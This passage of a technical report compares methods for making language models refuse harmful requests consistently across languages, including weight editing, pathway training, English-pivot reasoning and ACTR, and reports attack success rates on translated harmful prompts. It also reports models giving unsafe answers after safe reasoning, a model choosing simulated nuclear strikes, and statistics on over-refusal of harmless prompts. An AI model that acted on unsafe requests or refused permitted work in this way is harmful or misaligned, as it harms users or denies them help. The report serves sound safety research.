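| Earlier method with a fixed choice of layers | 21.2% | 21.5% |
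| Automatic choice of layers | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Automatic choice of modules | 19.3% | 21.8% |

Swapping reversed the damage from language training but left Qwen3 only slightly safer than the original model. In Llama, the English safety expert was safer on its own than either combined model.

The combined Llama models scored only about 1 to 2 points higher than the safety expert on general tests. With modules chosen automatically, they averaged 50.7% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 48.7% for the safety expert and 51.5% for the original model. These tests don't measure how fluently a model writes Bengali, though fluency may be the main reason to train a language expert. Swapping therefore makes most sense for a team that already has such an expert and wants to keep it. A team starting from the original Llama might do just as well with the 2,000 English examples.

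The Swahili figures are too uncertain to rank the methods. Qwen3Guard classed 27.2% of the original Qwen3's Swahili answers as unsafe, while Gemma 3 classed 72.9% of them as unsafe. People also checked 50 answers in each language. In Swahili, Qwen3Guard's labels matched theirs on 70% of the answers, and Gemma 3's labels matched on 64%.

### Editing weights without training

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate a change to the weights directly, without training runs. They first run translated harmful and harmless prompts through the model to find "safety neurons", the MLP units that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts. They then compare these neurons' activations on harmful prompts in another language with their activations on the English prompts, and the edit is meant to close the gap between the two.

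Let $X_{\text{low}}$ be the neurons' inputs for harmful prompts in the other language, $X_{\text{safe}}$ their inputs for harmless prompts, and $D$ the gap between the English activations and the current ones. The edit $\Delta W$ minimises:

$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The first term closes the gap, the second discourages changes to how the model processes harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The problem has an exact solution, so a computer can solve it in one pass.

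With one input, one neuron and one prompt of each kind, the solution is $\Delta w = x_{\text{low}}\,d\,/\,(x_{\text{low}}^2 + \gamma x_{\text{safe}}^2 + \lambda)$. Suppose a harmful Bengali prompt gives an input of 2 and an activation of 0.6, while the English version gives an activation of 1.0, so the gap $d$ is 0.4. If the harmless input is 1 and the penalty weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, then $\Delta w = 0.8/6 = 0.13$. The harmful Bengali activation rises to 0.87, but the harmless one also rises by 0.13. A real edit works with thousands of inputs, so it can more easily change the harmful activation without changing the harmless one.

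The method also limits the rank of $\Delta W$, which restricts the edit to a few main patterns of change. Ranks from 4 to 512 gave similar results.

The method needs translated harmful and harmless prompts but no answers to them. Liang and colleagues call the number of prompts small but don't report it. They tested the edit on 313 translated harmful prompts in each of English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. The average ASRs below are calculated from the paper's counts of unsafe answers.

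| Model | Original | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25.7% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The edit helped all four models and combined well with MPO. It was less effective in the weakest languages. In Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers in Bengali fell only from 98 to 60. In Hebrew, unsafe answers rose slightly in both Llama models, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46.

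The edit mostly preserved general ability, but the tests couldn't detect much damage in the smallest models. Llama 3.2 1B scored 26.54% on a multilingual version of MMLU before the edit and 27.22% after it, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5 3B, which started well above chance, fell from 47.18% to 44.87%. The study did not test for over-refusal.

The choice of prompts for the calculation strongly affects the results. The researchers used two kinds of "anchor" data to protect the model's ability. Leaving out one kind lowered Llama 3.2 1B's MGSM score to 11.02%, compared with 18.36% after the standard edit. Leaving out the other lowered the score to 0.11% and raised the ASR to 68.57%. An edit is quick to calculate, but a team should run the full set of tests on every edited model before using it.

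### Training only the shared safety pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* also looks for neurons linked to refusal, but groups them into pathways that run from layer to layer. It then trains only the weights along the English pathways:

1. For each language, score every MLP neuron by how much it contributes to refusals on 802 harmful prompts. In each layer, keep the top 3% and discard any that also rank in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts.
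2. Link two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to activate together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first one's activation clearly changes the second one's.
3. Compare the English pathways with those of other languages. The overlap is the shared part that may carry refusals between languages.
4. Fine-tune the model on harmful prompts with refusals, in English and in translation, while updating only the weights on the English pathways.

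This method needs both translated prompts and translated refusals, so it reduces the computing needed more than the data needed. The table compares average ASR on MultiJail prompts in 12 languages for different ways of training on the same data. LoRA is a common method that reduces computing by training small matrices added to the model.

| Weights trained | Share of parameters | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
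|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pathways | 0.46% to 0.71% | 9.61% | 8.96% | 26.94% |
| All weights | 100% | 8.70% | 8.89% | 24.48% |
| LoRA | 1.05% to 1.18% | 2.54% | 5.94% | 24.90% |
| Safety pathways | 0.46% to 0.71% | 2.54% | 4.97% | 8.29% |

Before training, the rates were 10.93% for Gemma and 31.91% for Llama. The paper gives three different starting rates for Qwen3 (15.17%, 28.11% and 43.87%), so it is unclear how much Qwen3 improved.

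Choosing the right pathways clearly mattered for Qwen3. In Llama, however, training random pathways also removed most of the unsafe answers, which suggests much of the improvement came from the data. LoRA matched the method in Gemma and came within one point of it in Llama. The comparison isn't entirely even, because LoRA and full training used a higher learning rate than the method and made five passes through the data instead of three.

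The target-language data was important too. After training on high-resource data alone, which in this study means English, Qwen3 had an ASR of 23.39% on MultiJail, compared with 8.29% after training on all the languages. Gemma's ASR was 3.87% with high-resource data alone and 2.29% with all the languages. When the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data, the average ASR in the omitted languages fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. Transfer through the shared pathways therefore worked well in Gemma but was not enough in Qwen3.

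General ability barely changed. Llama's score went from 40.67% to 40.93% on MGSM and from 51.85% to 51.40% on MMMLU. Unlike the other three studies, this one reports over-refusal. On XSTest, refusals of harmless prompts fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3, the model with the most to gain from the method. XSTest is in English, so the rise could be larger in Bengali or Swahili.

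### When the same words need different treatment

The consistency loss and weight editing both assume that a prompt and its translation should be treated the same way. This is reasonable for bomb-making instructions, but not for every local harm. If the training data contained the Persian sentence that calls a baby a "little monkey" and its English translation, the consistency loss would pull their representations together and could erase the difference between them, even though only the Persian one is an insult. The loss ignores anything the linear projection discards, so the representations can still differ in that part. Bu and colleagues didn't check whether knowledge of local harms survives in the discarded part.

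Laws, such as those on marijuana, vary by country rather than by language. A model should give the same answer in Spanish and English if both prompts name the same country. Prompts that name the country are therefore safer for consistency training than prompts that leave the model to guess it from the language.

None of the four training and editing studies tests whether its method erases such differences. All four evaluate safety on translated prompts, and pairwise agreement counts every difference between languages as a fault, even a justified one. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* acknowledges that checking a translation can't guarantee that a prompt is equally harmful in the other culture.

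Oppong and colleagues' paired literal and localized prompts come closest to testing whether consistency training would erase a real difference in harm. Within each language, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was almost identical for the two versions, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. But both versions were harmful, so the results can't answer that question.

A team could test this with about 100 prompts per language that native speakers consider more or less harmful than their English translations. It would run both versions through the model before and after training and count how often the model correctly treats them differently. The team should leave such prompts out of the consistency term. It can instead train on them as ordinary examples in the target language, with answers that native speakers have approved.

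## Reasoning or answering by way of English

A developer can also use an English pivot each time the model answers a request, with or without further training. Its appeal is that the model already refuses most reliably in English. There are three ways to handle a request in Swahili, for example, and the first two use English:

- A **translation pipeline** translates the request into English, has the model answer in English, and translates the answer back into Swahili.
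- With **English reasoning**, the model reads the Swahili request, reasons in English, and writes its answer in Swahili.
- With **native reasoning**, the model reasons and answers in Swahili.

Reasoning here means the text that many recent models write to work through a request before they answer it.

### Delay, cost and compounding errors

Suppose that in English a request takes 100 tokens, the reasoning 1,000 and the answer 400, and that Swahili needs 1.5 times as many tokens.

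| | Translation pipeline | English reasoning | Native reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 100 + 1,000 + 400 + 600 = 2,100 | 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 | 1,500 + 600 = 2,100 |
| Tokens before the user sees a word | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Main failure points | A translation changes the meaning, or the translator refuses | The model misreads the request, or its answer ignores its reasoning | The model reasons badly in Swahili or reaches the token limit |

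A pipeline can shorten the wait by translating the answer sentence by sentence, but then nothing can check the whole answer before the user starts reading it.

Errors compound differently for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose each translation step keeps the meaning 95% of the time. In English, the model answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless ones. When the translator distorts a harmful request, the model still gives harmful help 20% of the time. Before the answers go back into Swahili, the share of harmful requests that get harmful help is:

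$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 2.9\%$$

For harmless requests, both translations and the model's decision all have to go right:

$$0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 = 87.5\%$$

The pipeline is nearly as safe as the English model, but it fails 12.5% of harmless Swahili requests, compared with 3% in English. Measuring only the attack success rate (ASR) would miss these failures.

Reasoning in English avoids the two separate translation steps, but the model may comply with a harmful request even after its reasoning flags the danger. If the reasoning fails to flag 4% of harmful requests and the model complies with 5% of the rest, the attack success rate (ASR) is $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 8.8\%$, more than twice the 4% expected from the reasoning failures alone.

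### What translating the request gains

Translating into English first helps most in languages where the model is weak. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on general knowledge questions in ten languages, both in the original language and translated into English.

| Language | Correct, original language | Correct, translated first |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |
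| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |

Even on the tenth of questions with the worst translations, translating into English first raised accuracy from 53.2% to 67.3%. But the questions were multiple choice, so the test didn't cover the second half of the pipeline, translating a long answer back into Yoruba.

Translating into English may not help more capable models. In *When Language Shapes Thought*, a 2025 study of factual questions, the GPT and Gemini models did better with the original language than with an English translation for every language tested. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that translating in both directions made 8B models more fluent and correct in low-resource languages but did little for 70B models.

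Translating only when necessary can save money, but the model has to be taught when that is. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, found that models' reasoning often contains doubts about what a question means, but the models answer confidently anyway. They trained Qwen3 models to call a translator in such cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, or 1.1 if the model made a useful translator call and 0.9 if it made an unnecessary one.

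The 4B model's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. It called the translator mostly for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data. The tasks were all mathematics and science, so the study can't show how often a model would misunderstand a harmful request but skip the translation.

### Does English reasoning make answers safer?

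Researchers tried using English reasoning to improve safety as early as the first multilingual tests. In 2023, Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English and then respond in the original language, which reduced its unsafe answers by 42% on average.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four open reasoning models on 2,000 toxic prompts in each of seven languages. They controlled the reasoning language by prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's reasoning. For Russian prompts, the ASR was 11.5% with English reasoning and 16.1% with Russian reasoning. For the other six languages, the two rates differed by at most one percentage point, and English reasoning was slightly less safe for Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts.

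English reasoning can also make a model more aggressive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude Sonnet decided whether to launch nuclear weapons in a simulated conflict. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. But it launched in 40% of runs when the English prompt gave no instruction about reasoning. Being told to reason at length in English may therefore have mattered as much as the language. The result also comes from one scenario about a strategic decision, which is quite different from refusing a harmful request.

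### Replacing the reasoning

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested more directly whether better English reasoning would close the safety gap. They studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, which often reason in English whatever the language of the prompt. For each harmful prompt in another language, they replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version. The model then answered the original prompt.

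The table shows the ASR on MultiJail prompts.

| Language | Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning from English prompt | Gemma4-12B, own reasoning | Gemma4-12B, reasoning from English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
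| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
| Average | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

With 315 prompts per language, Qwen3's change amounts to one fewer unsafe answer out of 1,890. The ASR in English was 11.75% for Qwen3 and 4.76% for Gemma. The swap closed about 1% of the gap with English in Qwen3 and 12% in Gemma. If weaker reasoning had caused the whole gap, the swap should have brought the averages close to the English rates.

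The researchers blame a disconnect between the reasoning and the answer. On MultiJail, Qwen3 followed safe reasoning with an unsafe answer on fewer than 0.4% of English prompts, but on 5.71% of Bengali prompts and 6.67% of Nepali ones. They also found that the model attended less to its reasoning when writing answers in other languages than in English. The languages with the largest drop in attention relative to English tended to have the highest attack success rates.

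This disconnect explains more of the problem in Gemma than in Qwen3. Comparing the mismatch rates with the ASRs suggests that roughly 59% of Gemma's unsafe answers outside English followed safe reasoning, but only 27% of Qwen3's did. Most of Qwen3's unsafe answers therefore followed reasoning that was unsafe or made no sense.

The swap is evidence against relying on English reasoning alone, because a model can reason safely in English and still give a harmful answer in Nepali. But the swap usually replaced one piece of English reasoning with another, so it doesn't show whether English reasoning is safer than Nepali reasoning. It also doesn't test a translation pipeline, in which the model writes the answer in English too.

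Another option is to give the model an English translation alongside the original request. The teacher in the self-distillation study received both, plus an instruction to reason in English, which made it much safer than the student. In the ACTR swap, the model was not given the English request, which may be why the borrowed reasoning had so little effect. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models.

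### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

ACTR stands for "aligning cross-lingual thoughts and responses", and its remedy is to train the model to act on its own reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Translate 700 harmful prompts into the six languages in the table above.
2. Run the model on them with reasoning switched on and off. Silence individual units in its attention modules while it answers, and measure how much its internal representation changes.
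3. Select the units that rank in the top 3% when reasoning is on but not when it is off.
4. Have the model write eight pairs of reasoning and answer for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini labels each part as safe, unsafe or invalid.
5. Give a pair a reward of 1 if both parts are safe or both are unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Train only the selected units to make the rewarded pairs more likely.

The training signal for pair $i$ compares its reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the eight rewards:

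$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

If six of the eight pairs agree, $\mu$ is 0.75 and $s$ is 0.43. Each pair that agrees gets +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73, so training mainly pushes the model away from mismatches.

The reward doesn't favour safety directly, so a harmful answer that follows harmful reasoning earns 1. If all eight pairs are like that, the model learns nothing from the prompt. The researchers chose this reward because rewarding refusals directly could make the model refuse harmless requests.

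The table compares ACTR with other training methods. Each figure is the average ASR over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. AdvBench-X is a translated set of harmful instructions.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-X | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Gemma4-12B, AdvBench-X | Gemma4-12B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.79% | 12.94% | 1.97% | 7.70% |
| SFT | 0.91% | 6.98% | 1.68% | 4.21% |
| DPO | 7.98% | 8.14% | 1.59% | 4.05% |
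| MPO | 2.30% | 3.49% | 1.35% | 1.90% |
| ACTR | 0.29% | 1.90% | 0.72% | 1.03% |

ACTR had the lowest average in every column. Its advantage was largest in Bengali, Qwen3's weakest language here, where ACTR reduced the ASR on MultiJail from 15.87% to 4.13%. MPO reduced it to 6.35% and DPO to 15.40%.

The improvement also reached four languages that were not in the training data:

| Language | Qwen3-8B, before | After | Gemma4-12B, before | After |
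|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.86% | 1.27% | 8.25% | 3.49% |
| Javanese | 12.70% | 0.63% | 10.79% | 8.57% |
| Bulgarian | 11.75% | 0.95% | 10.79% | 5.40% |
| Vietnamese | 6.67% | 2.22% | 7.62% | 5.08% |

The Swahili result for Qwen3 is hard to interpret because many of the failures may have been incoherent rather than harmful, as in the self-distillation study. The ACTR evaluations also don't measure which language the model answered in.

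It's less clear that ACTR works for the intended reason. Making every answer safe where the reasoning was already safe would have lowered Qwen3's average ASR outside English only from 16.1% to about 11.7%. ACTR lowered the average over all seven languages to 1.63%, so it must also have changed the reasoning or made the model more likely to refuse in general.

The choice of units also made little difference to the ASR. With the same training applied to randomly chosen units, the average ASR on MultiJail across the seven languages was 1.90% for Qwen3 and 1.86% for Gemma, compared with 1.63% and 1.72% for ACTR. For Qwen3, the difference is about six answers out of 2,205. The main argument for choosing the units carefully is that over-refusal rose far more with random units.

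The selected units seem to matter for the model's existing safety. Silencing them in the original Gemma raised its ASR on MultiJail from 7.89% to 51.79%, while silencing the same number of random units raised it only to 9.43%.

### Translating the reasoning in the training data

A developer can instead train the model to reason safely in the user's language. Al Sahili tried this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), a five-week project for BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. The project used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English safety examples with written reasoning, and a 1.5B-parameter model that already reasons in the language of the prompt.

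GPT-4o mini translated the data into Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table shows the average share of safe answers in English and these four languages on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English prompts and reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

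Most of the gain in Al Sahili's results came from translating the prompts, although the paper emphasises the benefit of translating the reasoning. Translating the prompts added 14.5 points on StrongREJECT and 7.8 on JBB. Translating the reasoning as well added only another 2.1 points on StrongREJECT and 1.0 on JBB.

Translated reasoning often made the model safer in English too. Al Sahili suggests that the model learned a more general safety procedure from seeing it in several languages. The translations may instead have helped by giving the model more examples. Al Sahili doesn't report whether every run used the same number.

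This small experiment used one small model and an automatic judge. Results in Hindi were uneven, and the project didn't measure over-refusal. The results don't contradict ACTR, because ACTR's models usually reason in English, while this one reasons in the user's language. It would make sense to write the reasoning in training examples in the language the model will use when it answers real users.

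Translating the reasoning for 1,000 examples takes little computing. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), translating a billion tokens took about 750 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 45 minutes per language. Having speakers review those million tokens would cost far more money.

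### Errors that English introduces

Models usually solve problems better when they reason in English. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, confirmed this with open models on school mathematics and expert-level science questions. The advantage was larger for low-resource languages and for harder questions.

They also found a weakness, which they call getting "lost in translation". In one Hindi problem, Mike has five pen pals but stops writing to two of them. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, and he does the same in return. The task is to work out how long he spends writing each week if a page takes him six minutes. When the model reasoned in Hindi, it correctly counted two letters to each of three people and answered three hours. When it reasoned in English, it misread this as two letters in total and answered two hours.

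To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4o mini examine the wrong answers QwQ-32B gave after reasoning in English. On the mathematics problems, it attributed 77% of the errors to translation for low-resource languages and 30% for high-resource languages. On the science questions, the figures were 44% and 33%.

These are shares of the wrong answers only, so English reasoning could still be better overall. They are also approximate, because native speakers of Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali agreed with the judge on 77% of 150 examples. The judge was told to check only whether the English reasoning had omitted or mistranslated something, so the model might have got some of these questions wrong in the original language as well.

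The study didn't cover safety, but English reasoning could soften a harmful request in the same way, as translators did with some MultiJail prompts.

Models can also lose meaning when moving from English to the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined the middle layers of models during a word translation task with 108 language pairs. It found that models often solve the task internally but then fail to express the result in the target language. A safety system could therefore decide correctly to refuse but produce a garbled refusal.

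### A habit that instructions barely change

A developer can't get native reasoning just by asking for it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) studied how models plan tasks in 41 languages with a fixed set of five tools, including one called Translate. The researchers didn't run the tool calls the models wrote, so the study covers only planning.

Translate was the most used tool in all five sets of tasks the researchers adapted from public tests. About 99% of the reasoning text was in plain Latin characters, even for prompts in scripts such as Devanagari and Tamil. The researchers then told two models to reason in the task's language. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma-3-27B wrote any of its reasoning in such a script only 0.79% of the time, and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did so only 0.08% of the time.

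Removing the Translate tool didn't produce native reasoning either. Gemma used search and calculation more, while Qwen3 and Llama 4 switched to a summarising tool. In the three models that relied most on translation, the steps also became less similar between languages, after adjusting for plan length.

Prefilling works much better than instructions for getting a model to reason in the user's language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), prefilling raised the share of reasoning in that language from 46% to 98%. A developer who runs an open model can therefore control which language it reasons in, but an ordinary user who types an instruction may not be able to.

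Reasoning in the language of the question instead of English lowers accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. When Tam and colleagues prefilled the reasoning on a mathematics test, the average score for Swahili questions was 57.4% with English reasoning and 25.9% with Swahili reasoning. For Chinese questions, the average was 87.7% with English reasoning and 85.9% with Chinese reasoning. The loss tends to be smaller in larger models.

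### When to use a pivot

A translation pipeline is the sensible choice when a model writes a language badly but a good translator exists for it. Training can't easily fix the model's poor writing, and a slightly stiff translated answer is better for the user than an incoherent one. If the model understands and writes the language well, translation adds delay and errors for little gain. The developer can then let the model reason in English if it tends to, but should fix unsafe answers with training.

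Between these cases, when a model understands a language better than it refuses harmful requests in that language, it is worth trying to give it both the original request and an English translation. The original keeps local wording that the translation loses, and nobody has to translate the answer back. The developer's instructions should probably stay in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested four commercial models that could open a web page to help with a harmful request. They did so 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more often when the system instructions and tool descriptions were translated out of English.

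Whichever design a team chooses, it has to test the whole system in the user's language. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, translation mistakes never occur in an English test. The test should include harmless requests, where a pipeline's errors multiply, and prompts about local harms. For example, the Persian "little monkey" insult may reach an English model as an affectionate remark, in which case English safety training won't help the model recognise the insult.

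When a model reasons or answers by way of English, users lose accuracy and wait longer, and the answers may sound foreign or use the wrong level of politeness. Users also can't check reasoning in a language they don't read, so *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, trains models to reason in the user's language. Forcing a 4B model to do so without this training lowered its score by 2.17 points on average.

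A pipeline can give back some of that control by showing users, in their own language, how it interpreted the request. In the pen-pal problem, the line "Mike writes two letters a week in total", shown in Hindi, would have let a Hindi speaker correct the mistake before reading the wrong answer.

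## What the training costs: over-refusal, lost ability and answers in the wrong language

Most of the methods described so far make a model refuse more often in languages where it refused too little. The same training can also make it refuse harmless requests, weaken its general ability, or cause it to answer in English when the user wrote in another language. A team has to check for these problems in every language it serves, because an English test can miss them.

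### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Refusal training changes weights that also process harmless prompts. In simplified terms, the model scores each prompt for harm and refuses when the score passes a threshold. A harmless prompt with alarming words, such as a question about killing a background process, scores close to the threshold.

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, found some support for this account. They plotted models' internal representations of harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The three groups formed separate clusters, with the last group often near the boundary between the other two. The plots varied a good deal between languages.

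Training can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by lowering the threshold for refusal, but the model then refuses more harmless prompts too. Training can also lower ASR without this side effect by pushing the scores of harmful and harmless prompts further apart.

Lowering the refusal threshold can make a model refuse more harmless prompts in some languages than in others. Suppose, as an invented example, that harmless prompts in English score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.72, the ASR is 10% and the model refuses 4.3% of harmless prompts. In another language, harmless prompts score the same but harmful ones score only 2 on average. To keep the ASR at 10%, the threshold has to drop to 0.72, and the model refuses 23.6% of harmless prompts.

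Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift in low-resource languages, where their models refused 9.8% of harmless prompts. Lowering the attack success rate by moving the threshold alone would probably raise that figure sharply.

The wording that triggers a refusal also differs between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts about groups of people but no Swahili ones. Most of the refusals (61.5%) concerned race or ethnicity, so the model seems to have reacted to particular English words. By contrast, *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports that a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

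The amount of web text in a language doesn't fully explain how often models wrongly refuse requests in it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. The models wrongly refused far more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and text length didn't explain the difference.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found a difference in refusals between French and German that appeared only when users stated their job. They gave four small open models harmless prompts on topics such as violence and crime, with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. Averaged over five topics, the statement raised refusals by Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, from 1.6% to 25.0% in French but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German.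 The pattern was similar on real Swiss court judgments. Bare prompts alone would not have shown this difference, so it's worth including some test prompts written the way professionals would write them.

### Harmless prompts that make a fair test

Ordinary questions about cooking or homework reveal little, because almost no model refuses them. A useful test needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

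*How I Aligned Your Model* splits MSafeTemp's harmless prompts, which share templates with the harmful ones, into two groups. A model can answer "direct" prompts in full, while a good answer to a "bounded" prompt helps but leaves out dangerous detail. Only direct prompts count towards over-refusal, since refusing a bounded prompt isn't clearly a mistake.

Two benchmarks from 2025 extended this kind of testing beyond English. One of them, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages, including Malay and Bengali, and tests for oversensitivity. Lemofouet and colleagues note that it combines translated, culturally adapted and natively written prompts, so it can cover cases that exist only in one language.

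The other is MORBench, which Pan and colleagues built specifically to provoke over-refusal. It has 8,400 prompts, 100 for each of 12 categories in English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. The procedure was as follows:

1. An open model, Mixtral, wrote toxic prompts in each language and rewrote each one as several harmless prompts that still sound toxic.
2. Several models answered the rewritten prompts. The researchers kept 120 per language that many of the models refused.
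3. They calculated the direction in a model's internal representations that leads from harmful prompts to these wrongly refused ones.
4. They ranked the remaining prompts by how closely they followed that direction, removed any that were still toxic, and kept the highest-ranked.

One of the prompts asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights. Llama 2 7B and a 14B DeepSeek model both refused.

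MORBench scores greatly overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because Pan and colleagues selected prompts that models were likely to refuse. Mixtral also wrote the prompts separately in each language, so a higher score in Italian than in German may only mean that the Italian prompts were harder. MORBench is better suited to comparing one model before and after training. It has no low-resource languages, so most of the languages in this report need another test.

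### What MSafeTemp training did to refusals

*How I Aligned Your Model* gives the most detailed results on the trade-off. The researchers trained several models with SFT and then DPO on about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general examples. Some models were trained on only a sample of this mix. The researchers had to add short harmless requests because nearly all the short requests in the safety data would otherwise have been paired with refusals.

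The table shows results on HarmBench, the set of 200 harmful requests that they translated for testing. The last column isn't from the paper. It estimates how far apart the harm scores of harmful and harmless prompts are, in standard deviations, using a standard formula from signal detection theory:

$$\text{separation} = z(1 - \text{ASR}) - z(\text{over-refusal})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.975) = 1.96$. The result is approximate because the formula treats every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal.

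| Model and stage | ASR, other languages | Over-refusal, other languages | Over-refusal, English | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 10.3% | 2.7 |
| SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 10.3% | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 10.1% | 2.7 |
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 2.5 |
| SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 3.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 3.7 |
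| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 2.7 |
| SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 3.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 3.7 |

Olmo scored much higher on safety after training, but it got no better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused more of both in languages other than English. Its over-refusal in English stayed near 10% throughout, so an English-only test would have missed the increase in other languages.

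After training, Apertus gave fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals, both in English and in the other languages. Llama's attack success rate fell by almost 14 points, while its over-refusal rate rose by less than one point. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal is therefore avoidable, at least with this data and these two models.

Olmo's low starting over-refusal was probably misleading. The original model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the English prompts and 21.5% of those in other languages, so it seems to have refused less often outside English, whether or not the prompt was harmful. A very low over-refusal rate is therefore suspect in a language with a high ASR.

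### Why training on the model's own answers may help

DPO lowered over-refusal outside English in all three models. In this study the pairs came from the model that had just finished SFT:

1. The model writes three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one. It also writes one refusal because an instruction tells it to.
2. A judge model labels the answers.
3. For a harmful prompt, a refusal is the preferred answer and a harmful answer is the rejected one. If the model never gives a harmful answer, the prompt produces no pair.
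4. For a harmless prompt, a helpful answer is preferred and a refusal is rejected. If the model never refuses by itself, the refusal from the instruction takes that place.

For Apertus, this gave 53,184 harmless pairs and 5,088 harmful ones, so 91% of the pairs trained the model to answer harmless requests. Most harmful prompts dropped out because the model rarely answered them after SFT.

SFT trains the model only on good answers, whereas these pairs also include the refusals that SFT has just taught it to overuse. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they probably differ less in style than a human answer and a machine translation would. The model therefore mainly learns whether to help or refuse.

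However, the experiment can't separate the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of having ten times as many harmless pairs. Lim and colleagues' Singlish model over-refused badly when the second stage of training had no safe prompts, which suggests that the proportion of harmless examples matters a great deal. A fair comparison would use the same number of harmless pairs with answers from another model.

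### How many of the refusals are mistakes?

An over-refusal rate is only as reliable as the "harmless" labels it is based on. In 300 judgements of MSafeTemp's harmless labels, native or fluent speakers accepted only 65%, called 19.0% wrong, were unsure about 12.3% and skipped 3.3%.

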